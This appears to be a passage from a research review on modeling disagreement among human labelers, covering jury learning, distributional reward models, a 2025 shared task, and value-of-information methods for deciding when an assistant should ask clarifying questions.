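Jury learning uses predictions about individuals to let a developer decide whose votes count. Gordon and colleagues used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. The 17,280 raters had also reported their gender, race, political views and other characteristics. The model combines a representation of the comment with one of the rater and one of the groups the rater belongs to, much as a film service predicts a viewer's opinion. It works as follows:

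1. The developer fills 12 seats by description, for example six women and six men, or four people from the group that a comment is about.
2. The software draws matching raters from the dataset at random.
3. The model predicts each juror's rating of the new comment, and the software averages them.
4. The software repeats the draw many times and returns the median of the juries' averages, along with how often the juries reached the opposite verdict.

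The model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model. Some improvement was inevitable, since the ordinary model makes the same prediction for everyone. But a version given only the raters' group memberships was still off by 0.81 points, so most of the improvement came from what the model had learned about individuals. A developer therefore shouldn't treat a demographic group as having one opinion.

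The ordinary model was also less accurate for Black raters than for White raters, with errors of 1.12 and 0.87 points, while the jury model's errors were 0.65 and 0.60. Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 online moderators to design juries, and could analyze 16 of the juries. The share of non-White people in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and using them changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of jury therefore matters, but whether the new decisions were better depends on whose judgment should count.

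A jury can contain only people who have already labeled examples in the dataset, and the developer can select them only by characteristics that the dataset records. A model predicts the jurors' votes, so the votes can misrepresent the jurors' views even when the jury has the right members.

### Whom do these models predict badly?

People with unusual views would benefit most from models of individual labelers, but these models predict their labels less accurately than other people's. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms, including a version of the model with separate outputs, on 46 English datasets. For each labeler, they measured how often other people had given the same text a different label and compared this with the algorithms' errors on labels held back from training.

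The error was higher for labelers who disagreed more with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the mean squared error rose by 0.025 times the squared rating range, or 250 squared points on a scale from 0 to 100. A typical error of 30 points would rise to about 34. The difference is moderate but consistent, and it remained when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

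One likely reason is that these models fill gaps in one person's data with other people's labels, which works well only for someone who usually agrees with them. But a person who clicks at random also disagrees with the others and is impossible to predict. The study doesn't separate unusual views from careless work, so it can't show how much of the extra error affects people who really hold minority views.

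Labelers who had supplied fewer labels weren't clearly harder to predict. The estimated effect was 0.001 per standard deviation, and the true effect could easily be zero. This seems to conflict with the result on the Reddit comments, but that may be because Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues counted errors on the majority label, to which poorly trained outputs contributed votes, while Lowmanstone and colleagues measured errors on each person's own labels. Lowmanstone and colleagues' result is also only a correlation, since they didn't remove labels from the training data to test the effect.

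### Reward models that output a distribution

A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each answer a single score. Its formula follows from assuming that each person values an answer at that score plus random noise, and that the noise has the same spread for every answer.

Because of this assumption, a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels can express disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. The best score difference is zero both when half of the labelers strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, and when nobody cares and people choose at random.

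A mean-and-variance model gives each answer a range of values instead. It assumes that people's opinions of answer A follow a bell curve with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A, and likewise for B. The chance that A wins is then

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. A wide curve means that people disagree about how good the answer is. (*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case of a more general model that outputs distributions.)

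The votes alone don't fully determine these curves. Fang and colleagues point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. Zhang and colleagues use more of the labelers' information, namely ties and the strength of each preference. In their version, a labeler calls a tie if the difference between the two values is less than 0.5 in either direction, has a slight preference if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and has a significant preference if it is larger. These fixed boundaries set the scale. Suppose two pairs of answers both have an average difference of zero, but opinions vary much more on one of them:

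| Verdict | Standard deviation of the difference: 0.5 | Standard deviation of the difference: 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0.1% | 23% |
| A slightly better | 16% | 17% |
| Tie | 68% | 20% |
| B slightly better | 16% | 17% |
| B significantly better | 0.1% | 23% |

Bradley–Terry would give both pairs, the near tie and the strong split, a 50% chance that A wins. The mean-and-variance model can tell them apart because it learns to match the share of labelers who gave each of the five verdicts. The training also allows for people judging similar answers similarly, by treating the two answers' values as more closely correlated when more labelers called a tie.

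The five-class model, also by Zhang and colleagues, uses the 1-to-5 ratings in HelpSteer2. For each answer, it predicts the share of labelers who would give each rating, and the average predicted rating is the answer's score. Unlike a bell curve, the predicted distribution can peak at both ends of the scale. To find divisive answers, the researchers multiply the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. An answer with 30% of each gets 0.09, while one with 2% of each gets 0.0004. The model can't be trained on MultiPref because that dataset contains only comparisons.

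### How well do they find divided pairs?

Zhang and colleagues trained each kind of reward model from Llama 3 8B and tested it on 500 new pairs per dataset. Accuracy is the share of labelers' preferences that the model predicted correctly. Detection is the probability that the model ranks a pair that strongly divides people above one on which they agree, so random ranking would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
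|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, trained only on who won | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained on all five verdicts | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five classes | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The Bradley–Terry models were no better than chance. Size didn't help, as Nemotron, a published reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored only 0.40 on MultiPref. The new models scored 0.58 to 0.65. The mean-and-variance model lost no accuracy, and the five-class model lost about two percentage points.

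These improvements are real but modest. Suppose a developer uses the mean-and-variance model to flag the 10% of MultiPref pairs it ranks as most divided. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for strongly divided pairs and for other pairs, about 20% of the flagged pairs would be strongly divided, compared with 11% of the whole dataset. For the five-class model on HelpSteer2, about 30% would be, compared with 15%. Either model would help a developer choose which pairs more people should check, but each would miss about four in five of the strongly divided pairs.

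The small test sets also make the numbers uncertain. If 11% of 500 pairs are strongly divided, the MultiPref result depends on about 55 pairs, and the true value could plausibly be from 0.53 to 0.70. On HelpSteer2, the new mean-and-variance model's score of 0.582 is practically the same as the older version's 0.573. The new model is clearly more accurate there, though, because the older version could hardly predict which answer people preferred.

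Fang and colleagues propose another way to fix the scale of the curves. They add two labels to each answer, one for whether its quality is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people would place an answer above the lower one and 16% above the upper one, its mean must be 0 and its standard deviation 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. Fang and colleagues prove that two thresholds are always enough, and report better reward models and better assistants on four datasets with diverging preferences.

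Existing datasets rarely have such labels, so the researchers mostly get them from another reward model or a model judge. That source gives each answer one score, which determines both labels, so the labels contain nothing about how people would differ over the answer. That information still has to come from the preference votes. The missing scale also can't explain why the older models detected disagreement so poorly, because doubling all the means and standard deviations doesn't change which pairs a model ranks as most divided.

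### Simple methods against complicated ones

The largest direct comparison of training methods favors the simplest. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, tested 14 methods on six datasets that include individual annotators' labels. The tasks were detecting hate speech, offensive language, misogyny in Arabic, and moral sentiment; judging inferences; and sorting legal problems by area of law. They used language models of about 100 million parameters and, for the English datasets, Llama 3 8B.

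They also introduced a measure called soft accuracy. For each label, it takes the smaller of two numbers, the share of people who chose the label and the probability the model gave it, and then adds up the results. On the 60–40 comment, the 99–1 prediction gets 0.6 + 0.01 = 0.61, and the 60–40 prediction gets 1. Ordinary accuracy would be 1 for both. Soft accuracy is also stricter than an older measure based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If people split evenly and a model predicts 20–80, the older measure gives over 0.9, while soft accuracy gives 0.7.

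Repeated labeling and soft labels did best overall. Each clearly beat majority labels in 68 of 78 comparisons, where a comparison is one combination of dataset, model and measure. Most of the exceptions were on measures that score only the top label, where repeated labeling did not clearly beat majority labels in 7 of 26 comparisons and soft labels did not in 8. On measures of the whole distribution, there were only 3 and 2 exceptions in 52 comparisons. Keeping the votes may therefore help little when a developer needs only the most common label, but it almost always helps when the developer needs to know how labelers split.

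More complicated methods usually didn't help. Models that predict each labeler separately and then combine the predictions ranked fourth and fifth on average. Methods that gave more weight to items labeled by people who tend to side with the majority ranked lower still. Even training directly on the measure used for testing did no better than the two simple methods in 23 of 26 comparisons.

Repeated labeling did better than soft labels with Llama on two of the datasets, but it can take a lot of compute. On ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item, it makes the training data 100 times larger. Training longer on soft labels didn't eliminate the difference. Kurniawan and colleagues suspect that a large model benefits from being able to fit one vote at a time, but they haven't tested this. None of the datasets contains preferences between an assistant's answers, so the ranking may not hold for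 reward models.

### The 2025 shared task

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third Learning With Disagreements shared task, a competition in which research teams work on the same data. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets. Two were large, one with ratings of sarcasm in English and the other with yes-or-no labels for irony in nine languages. The other two had only 500 items each, all labeled by the same four people. One of these is VariErr, and the other has ratings of how closely two questions match in meaning.

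Teams could predict the distribution of labels for each item, each person's label, or both. To score distributions over separate categories, the organizers added up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. For ratings, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also measures how far votes would have to move along the scale, so predicting a 6 when the actual rating is 1 counts as a larger error than predicting a 2. To score individual labels, they used the error rate or, for ratings, the average error as a share of the scale's length. One simple baseline guessed at random, and another always gave the most common answer in the training data.

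The table compares Opt-ICL, which won both tasks, with the third-placed system, twinhter, and the most-common-answer baseline. Lower numbers are better, and they can be compared only within the same row and task.

| Dataset | Distribution: Opt-ICL | Distribution: twinhter | Distribution: baseline | Individuals: Opt-ICL | Individuals: twinhter | Individuals: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
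| Sarcasm | 0.746 | 0.835 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.228 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.319 | 0.316 |
| Question matching | 1.200 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.119 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| VariErr | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.270 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Predicting how individual labelers would answer was hard when there were many of them. On the irony dataset, which had 506 labelers, the winning system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong and the baseline got 31.6% wrong. Across all four datasets, the baseline ranked fifth of 11 entries at predicting individual labels and eighth of 15 at predicting label distributions.

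The predicted distributions for irony also improved only a little. The winner's predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Much of that error was probably unavoidable, because each item had only about five labels on average. If 30% of people would call a reply ironic, the share among five random labelers differs from 30% by 17 points on average.

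Results were much better for the two small datasets. On VariErr, twinhter's error rate for individuals was 12%, about a third of the baseline's. Four people each labeled hundreds of items, so a model has plenty of data on each person's habits. The leading systems also used the labelers' written explanations, which most datasets don't have. But each of these test sets had only 50 items, so the exact ranking is unreliable.

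### What the winning systems had in common

The three leading systems predicted each person's label, then combined these predictions into a distribution. Opt-ICL further trained a large language model on each dataset and put as many of a labeler's past labels into the prompt as possible. These examples accounted for much of its success, while demographic information made almost no difference. The second-placed submission, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), involved no training and gave GPT-4o ten of each person's past labels. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, prompted a reasoning model without any examples from labelers. Their system came fifth at predicting distributions but did worse than the baseline at predicting individuals' labels.

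Ignatev and colleagues' models reproduced some labelers' personal habits well. In the question-matching data, one labeler often rated unrelated questions 0 where others gave negative ratings, and the models predicted this habit for that labeler only. However, they often predicted that everyone would agree on items that looked straightforward but had divided the labelers. In one exchange, someone reminisced about old Indian coins and a silver rupee, and another person replied by asking how old they were. More than half of the labelers called the reply ironic, but the models didn't predict this.

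These results don't contradict those of Kurniawan and colleagues, whose models of individuals performed worse than models trained on soft labels. Their models of individuals had a separate output for each person, like those of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, while the best systems in the shared task learned from a person's past labels in the prompt. The studies also used mostly different data. Soft labels or repeated labeling are the sensible choice for a developer who has only vote counts. If the developer has many labels from each person, modeling individuals may better predict how people split and can also show who is on each side.

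The shared task tested systems only on labelers who had also supplied training labels. It didn't measure how well the systems predict new people's labels, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for assistants because most of their users have never labeled anything, and a system that imitates known labelers well may still predict those users' judgments poorly.

### How much people disagree, but not why

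A model that learned soft labels perfectly would give the same output for the 7–3 vote on coffee as for a pair on which three of ten labelers prefer longer answers. A wide curve in a mean-and-variance model also doesn't show why the labelers disagreed.

Models of individual labelers can give some hint of why people disagree. If the same three people dissent on many questions about health but not on other topics, the pattern suggests that they share a concern. To see that pattern, the developer needs labels from the same people on many such questions. Anonymous comparisons aren't enough. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that developers can't identify the types of labelers in a group from votes on pairs of answers, and need rankings of three or more answers to do so.

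Few researchers have tried to model the causes of disagreement. In their survey, Xu and Jurgens find that most methods attribute disagreement to differences between labelers, and that few represent the ambiguity of the text or the design of the task. Methods for explaining a model's output mostly address why the model produced a label, and seldom why people would choose different ones. A developer could therefore accurately predict a 60–40 split between labelers without being able to tell whether one more sentence from the user would resolve the disagreement.

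## When does disagreement mean that an assistant should ask?

Asking the user can help only if labelers disagreed about something the user knows. Even then, the assistant should ask only if the answer would improve the reply enough to justify the trouble of answering. You can't tell from a 70–30 vote whether either condition holds. Decision theory has a standard way to calculate what a piece of information is worth before you obtain it, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to assistants that have to choose between asking and acting.

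### What a question is worth

Suppose 7 of 10 people read a request one way and 3 read it another way, and users who send it intend the two meanings in the same proportions. A reply to the intended meaning scores 1, and a reply to the other meaning scores 0.

1. If the assistant answers immediately, it should choose the more common reading. Its reply is then worth 0.7 on average.
2. If it asks which reading the user means and gets a clear answer, its reply is worth 1.
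3. The question therefore adds 0.3, so asking pays if it costs the user less than 0.3 of a right answer.

The general formula is

value of a question = Σ P(y) × V(y) − V(now)

where V(now) is the expected worth of the best reply the assistant could give immediately, P(y) is the probability that the user gives answer y, and V(y) is the expected worth of the best reply after that answer. The assistant subtracts the cost of the question and asks only if the result is above zero.

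The same vote can justify different amounts of effort, depending on the stakes. If a wrong guess does harm and is worth −2 instead of 0, answering immediately is worth only 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and asking first adds 0.9. Dong and colleagues varied the stakes by making a right guess worth 1 when the task was to identify an animal and 10 when it was to identify a disease.

The calculation also depends on how often the user's answer points to the right reading. If it does so only 90% of the time, the question adds 0.2 instead of 0.3. At 70%, the question adds nothing, because an answer that points to the less common reading would make the two readings equally likely and give the assistant no reason to change its reply.

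The downside of asking is harder to estimate than the benefit, and it varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that work on several tasks for one person, where a question about one task takes up attention that another may need. But an agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their tasks.

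### Answering every reading at once

The assistant can also cover both readings in one reply. Suppose this reply is worth 1 − d, where d is the burden of reading the extra text. Asking a question, which burdens the user by c, is then the best choice only if c is smaller than both 0.3 and d. For the coffee question, the extra text is one sentence about blood pressure, so d might be only 0.05, and most questions would burden the user more than that. With eight readings instead of two, d could be large enough to make asking the better choice.

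People seem to reason in roughly this way. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bar had four or eight drinks, half cocktails and half soft drinks. The customer was either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one. Participants chose between listing everything, listing one kind, and asking what the customer wanted.

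The researchers then fitted a model in which people ask more often when their best immediate reply is much worse than what they could do with full information. The average values they estimated give these losses, where a perfect reply is worth 1:

| Drinks | What the customer wants | Best immediate reply | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | Either kind equally likely | List everything | 0.32 |
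| Eight | Almost certainly one kind | List that kind | 0.17 |
| Four | Either kind equally likely | List everything | 0.11 |
| Four | Almost certainly one kind | List everything | 0.11 |

The expected loss equals the value of a fully informative question. It depends on uncertainty only when the list is long, and people behaved accordingly. With eight drinks, they asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. With four, uncertainty had no clear effect on how often they asked, but it made them more likely to list everything. Participants chose among prepared replies in imagined situations, so people might behave differently in a real bar.

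Language models can't always list the right readings. The model that Saparina and Lapata trained to list readings found every recorded answer for 61% of the ambiguous questions about a text and for 74% of the ambiguous database requests. When questions about a text were clear, only 41% of the answers it listed matched the recorded one, so users would often have to read past interpretations that nobody intended. Saparina and Lapata consider this better than a silent wrong guess where safety is at stake. That is reasonable, but for everyday requests the benefit may not justify the extra reading.

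### Disagreement that a question can't resolve

Labelers might split 70–30 between the same two kinds of answer on two requests, but for different reasons. On the first, the majority and the minority read the request differently, and they would all agree if they knew which reading the user meant. On the second, everyone read the request the same way, but three in ten labelers clicked the wrong answer.

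The entropy of the vote is 0.88 bits in both cases. In the first case, asking the user which reading they meant removes all of that entropy, and the question is worth 0.3. In the second, asking removes none of it and only wastes the user's time, because the labelers' slips don't depend on what the user meant.

Real votes are often a mixture. The part of the disagreement that a question about the reading can resolve is

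H(vote) − H(vote | reading)

where H(vote | reading) is the average entropy that remains among people who take the same reading. Here is an imaginary mixed case:

| Reading | Share of labelers | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Both together | 100% | 70% | 30% |

The entropy is 0.47 bits among people who take reading 1 and 0.97 bits among those who take reading 2, for a weighted average of 0.67. The question therefore removes 0.88 − 0.67 = 0.21 bits. If the assistant asks, it can give answer A for reading 1 and B for reading 2, which satisfies 78% of people, compared with 70% if it gives everyone A. This gain of 8 percentage points is about a quarter of the gain when readings explain the whole split.

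A developer who has only the vote can't tell these three cases apart. A rule that made the assistant ask which reading the user meant whenever labelers disagree would probably produce many useless questions, since Zhang and colleagues found that the answers were based on different readings in only about a fifth of the diverging pairs they coded.

### Why questions about taste are often not worth asking

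Users can usually say what they like, so a question can resolve a disagreement about taste, but asking may improve the response very little. Suppose 7 of 10 people prefer a brisk answer about coffee and 3 prefer a careful one. An answer in the style a person prefers is worth 1, and an answer in the other style is worth 0.9. If the assistant writes the brisk answer without asking, the average value is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so asking about style would add only 0.03.

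This question removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty, as much as the question about readings, but is worth a tenth as much. A system that chooses questions by information gain, the expected fall in entropy, would rate the two equally. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) criticize information gain for this reason in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*.

Some questions about taste are worth asking. If a cooking assistant serves meat to a vegetarian, the meal may be useless to them. An assistant that remembers the user's reply can also reuse it. Raising the chance of a right answer by 0.03 on each of 50 later requests adds up to 1.5 more right answers on average.

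### Estimating what the user means

An assistant normally has no votes on the request it receives, so it has to estimate the possible readings and their probabilities. Intent-Sim, an early method from *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023), has a language model write a clarifying question and then answer it ten times as if it were the user. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing, and the entropy of the groups measures how ambiguous the request is. In one example, a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. The simulated user wanted the number she won in 80% of replies and the number of nominations in 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits.

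Zhang and Choi wanted to separate ambiguity from ignorance. A model may answer inconsistently because it doesn't know the facts, and the user can't help with that. Zhang and Choi therefore simulated the user's intent instead of the final answer, to pick out the cases in which the user can help.

Zhang and Choi let the system ask about only 10% of the items in each test. Choosing those items at random would have produced 10% of the improvement gained by asking about every item. Intent-Sim produced between 6% and 24% across six combinations of task and model. It did more than twice as well as random choice in one combination and worse in another. The models were GPT-3 and Llama 2, and newer ones may simulate users better.

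In the same study, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy on ambiguous factual questions by 18 percentage points when every reading counted equally, and by 10 points when Zhang and Choi sampled the readings from the answers that the dataset's original labelers had given. Many questions have possible readings that few people intend, such as taking "Boston" to mean the town in Georgia. A list of possible readings therefore overstates the need to ask, and a distribution of labels can correct for this.

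Entropy over intents still leaves out the stakes and the burden that a question puts on the user. Dong and colleagues' method accounts for both. Across four kinds of task and several levels of burden per question, it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand.

REVOIR, the system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, works in a similar way:

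1. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and gives each a weight.
2. It drafts several questions and simulates how the user would answer each one under each possible intent.
3. It estimates how good its reply would be after each answer, and subtracts the costs.
4. It asks the best question if this is worth more than acting immediately.

In one test, the assistant had to prepare a meal in a simulated kitchen for a user with undisclosed preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about as many as an assistant that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions.

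The gains were smaller on ambiguous factual questions. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B when the conversation ends with the assistant's answer. A model judge scored correctness from 0 to 1.

| Method | Questions per request | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, shortest messages | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, longest messages | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Information gain, shortest messages | 2.0 | 0.526 |
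| Information gain, longest messages | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Reword the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR's first two questions together improved the score by about 0.04, and the next three or four added less than 0.02. Real users might not answer two questions for a gain as small as 0.04. REVOIR asked them because its formula didn't penalize messages below a word limit, and in the kitchen the researchers set the penalty for a question at 0.0005. The number of questions therefore reflects these settings more than users' patience. Language models also simulated the users, so the experiments show that the calculation can choose useful questions, but not how many questions people would tolerate.

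More reasoning was not an effective substitute for the calculation. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4 mini to reason before deciding whether to ask, it asked very few questions at the higher reasoning settings, and its answers didn't improve consistently.

### When a correction is cheaper than a question

Many assistants can act first and let the user correct them. Suppose the user always notices a wrong guess, and having to correct it lowers the value of the result by k. With the 7–3 split, three users in ten have to make a correction, so acting immediately is worth 1 − 0.3k on average. Asking everyone is worth 1 − c. Asking is therefore better only if c is less than 0.3k, which means a correction must lower the value by more than three times as much as a question does.

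REVOIR asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct it. In that case, it needed at most about 3.6 questions and corrections in total per request and reached a correctness of 0.57. When users couldn't correct it, it asked up to 5.6 questions and reached 0.55. Systems that chose questions by information gain or by a fixed limit on uncertainty did not cut back in this way.

The argument for acting before asking fails if the mistake can't be undone or if the user can't see it, as may happen with the upbeat answer about coffee.

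### Do people ask when a request is ambiguous?

If ambiguity were a sufficient reason to ask, people would ask clarifying questions mostly after ambiguous instructions. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, checked this in about 100 conversations from the building game Minecraft. In each conversation, one player could see a target structure and told another player how to build it. Experts had marked phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the red end", and other researchers had marked the clarifying questions.

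The link between ambiguous references and clarifying questions was weak. Among 182 clarifying questions and 40 ambiguous references of the two kinds studied, Madge and colleagues found only one case in which a question came close to an ambiguous reference. Builders usually placed the blocks and then asked a question such as "like that?" They did ask about missing details, such as a block's color or orientation. By contrast, the language models in the study asked more about ambiguous references and less about missing details.

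The builders' decision to act before asking makes sense if mistakes take little effort to correct. A misplaced block is easy to move, and many of the ambiguous phrases were harmless, as when an architect said "that's perfect" without specifying what was perfect. But acting first sometimes led to extra work, as when one builder guessed what "the same thing on the other side" meant and then had to make extensive changes. Madge and colleagues did not test whether more questions would have saved the players time, so the study shows how people behave but not whether they should ask more often.

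Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, found a similar pattern in CoDraw, a game in which one player describes a clip-art scene and another draws it. In 2,274 opening instructions, the describer mentioned an object without giving its size. The drawer replied with a clarifying question 23% of the time, and only 27% of these questions were about size, so drawers asked for the missing size in about 6% of cases. When the location was missing, they asked for it in about 24% of cases. Drawers may find it easier to guess a size than a location, or may expect to hear the size later.

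People in the same position differ widely in whether they ask a question, so a record of someone asking is a poor guide to when an assistant should ask. Testoni and Fernández tested this with a small drawing model that could ask about an object's size. The table compares rules for when to ask.

| When the model asked | Correct sizes | Similarity to the target scene (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 76.9% | 3.31 |
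| Where human players had asked about size | 77.3% | 3.31 |
| When it was very uncertain | 82.4% | 3.36 |
| When it was at least slightly uncertain | 87.3% | 3.40 |

Asking when the model was uncertain improved similarity significantly, but asking where people had asked did not. With the strictest uncertainty rule, the model asked about one question per drawing, and accuracy on sizes rose by 5.5 points. With the loosest, it asked about 3.5, and the additional questions added another 4.9 points. As with REVOIR, later questions helped less than earlier ones. The whole scene improved only slightly, partly because size is only one of the things the similarity score measures.

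Stakes also affect whether people ask, but perhaps less than they should. In a second experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to ask before acting on an instruction. Their ratings rose by about 20 points on a 100-point scale when there were two possible actions instead of one, but no further when there were three. Making a mistake more serious had a much smaller effect, even though the scenarios ranged from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door. People may use a simple rule, such as asking whenever they are unsure at all, and adjust it only slightly for the consequences.

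### What questions do to satisfaction, trust and effort

Madge and colleagues, like Testoni and Fernández, studied when people ask, but whether an assistant should ask also depends on how users react to being asked. Zheng and colleagues' study of everyday decisions gives some of the first detailed evidence on this. Half of the 180 participants answered two questions before seeing each recommendation, and the other half saw it immediately.

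| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Recommendations that prompted a request to fit personal preferences better | 19% | 11% |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups, but most people who were asked questions agreed that the questions made them trust the final recommendation more. Only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. The drop in requests based on preferences suggests that the questions prevented some later corrections.

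These results suggest that a question can be very little trouble for the user, but the conditions were favorable. Researchers had selected the questions for relevance, and each had two prepared options. Badly chosen questions or a longer series of them could easily be more annoying. The review time also excludes the time participants spent answering, so the study doesn't show whether questions saved time overall.

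The last row of the table shows a drawback of asking that the simple calculation omits, because the calculation assumes that the assistant replies correctly once it knows what the user wants. In this study, two of every three recommendations broke a requirement that the user had stated, and people who had answered questions accepted more of these flawed recommendations. They accepted 60% when the error was in the part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. An assistant that asks about a topic should therefore check that part of its answer more carefully. Even without questions, people accepted 39% of the flawed recommendations, so an assistant can't rely on users to correct it.

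### Can labelers show what a user meant?

One objection to using labelers' votes in this calculation is that labelers are third parties who have to guess at someone else's intent, and several studies suggest that people are not very good at this. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked writers which emotions they had expressed and compared their answers with labels from other people and from language models. Both kinds of labeler had significant limitations, though the models almost always did better. Human labelers did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people who judged answers to coding requests from another user's perspective found the task difficult, and several sometimes skimmed long answers.

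The objection is strong if the developer treats the votes as a measurement of what users mean. If 30% of labelers choose a reading, it doesn't follow that 30% of users intend it. Even a unanimous vote can be misleading, because the user may have meant something no labeler thought of. But disagreement among labelers can still be evidence that a request is unclear. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes labelers who are good at detecting what a community believes from labelers who represent the community because they belong to it. By analogy, labelers who read a request differently show that it can mislead competent readers, because they are such readers themselves, even if none of them can tell what the user meant. Like the labelers, the assistant has only the user's words to go on, so it should hesitate to trust its first reading when careful people disagree about the meaning.

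For this purpose, labelers have to report how they understood the request, because their preferences between answers may reflect taste or carelessness rather than a different reading of the request. Developers could improve the estimate by asking the people who wrote the requests what they meant, at least for a sample, and comparing the writers' replies with the labelers' readings.

A second objection is that a particular user has context that the labelers lacked. Zhang and Choi acknowledge that the distribution of intents changes with time, place and person. An assistant may know the user's location, earlier messages or stated preferences, and can use them to update the labelers' vote shares. Suppose 7 of 10 labelers think "What is a transformer?" refers to the neural network and 3 think it refers to the electrical device. The user has just been asking about wiring, which is 20 times as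 likely for someone who means the device as for someone who means the network. The odds are then 0.7 to 0.3 × 20, or 0.7 to 6, so the best guess is now the device, with a probability of about 90%. Asking would raise the chance of interpreting the user correctly by only about 0.1, instead of 0.3 without the context.

Context can also make a question more valuable. If someone who means the device is only twice as likely to have written the earlier messages, the odds are 0.7 to 0.6, so the two readings are almost equally likely and a question is worth 0.46. An assistant that asked whenever labelers split by some fixed amount would therefore bother the first user unnecessarily and might fail to ask the second.

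## How can labels from several people teach an assistant when to ask?

Most language models answer immediately even when they can recognize that a request is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* measured this on AmbigQA, a dataset of real Google searches for which people listed the answers to every plausible reading. Most of the ten models flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but they almost never asked the user anything when told to answer the same questions. The Claude models asked most often, on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

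Part of this gap comes from how the study measured it. Without the passages, several models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition of ambiguity was a tendency to say "ambiguous". AmbigQA's labelers also interpreted ambiguity broadly, recording both "29 August 1949" and "7:00 a.m." as answers to when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) points to a question about who took control of the Italian government in 1922, with the answers "Benito Mussolini" and "the Fascists". An assistant that gives both answers in one sentence has no reason to ask which one the user meant.

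The ten models were no newer than GPT-4.1, but newer models also seldom ask. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested models on a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and the model has to find and place it. As the descriptions got vaguer, the models' error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and the entropy of their stated beliefs about which piece the person meant rose from 1.9 to 4.0 bits. Yet GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification after only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions. Many instructions were clear enough to need no question, but the models also went ahead without asking on most of the turns where they were least certain.

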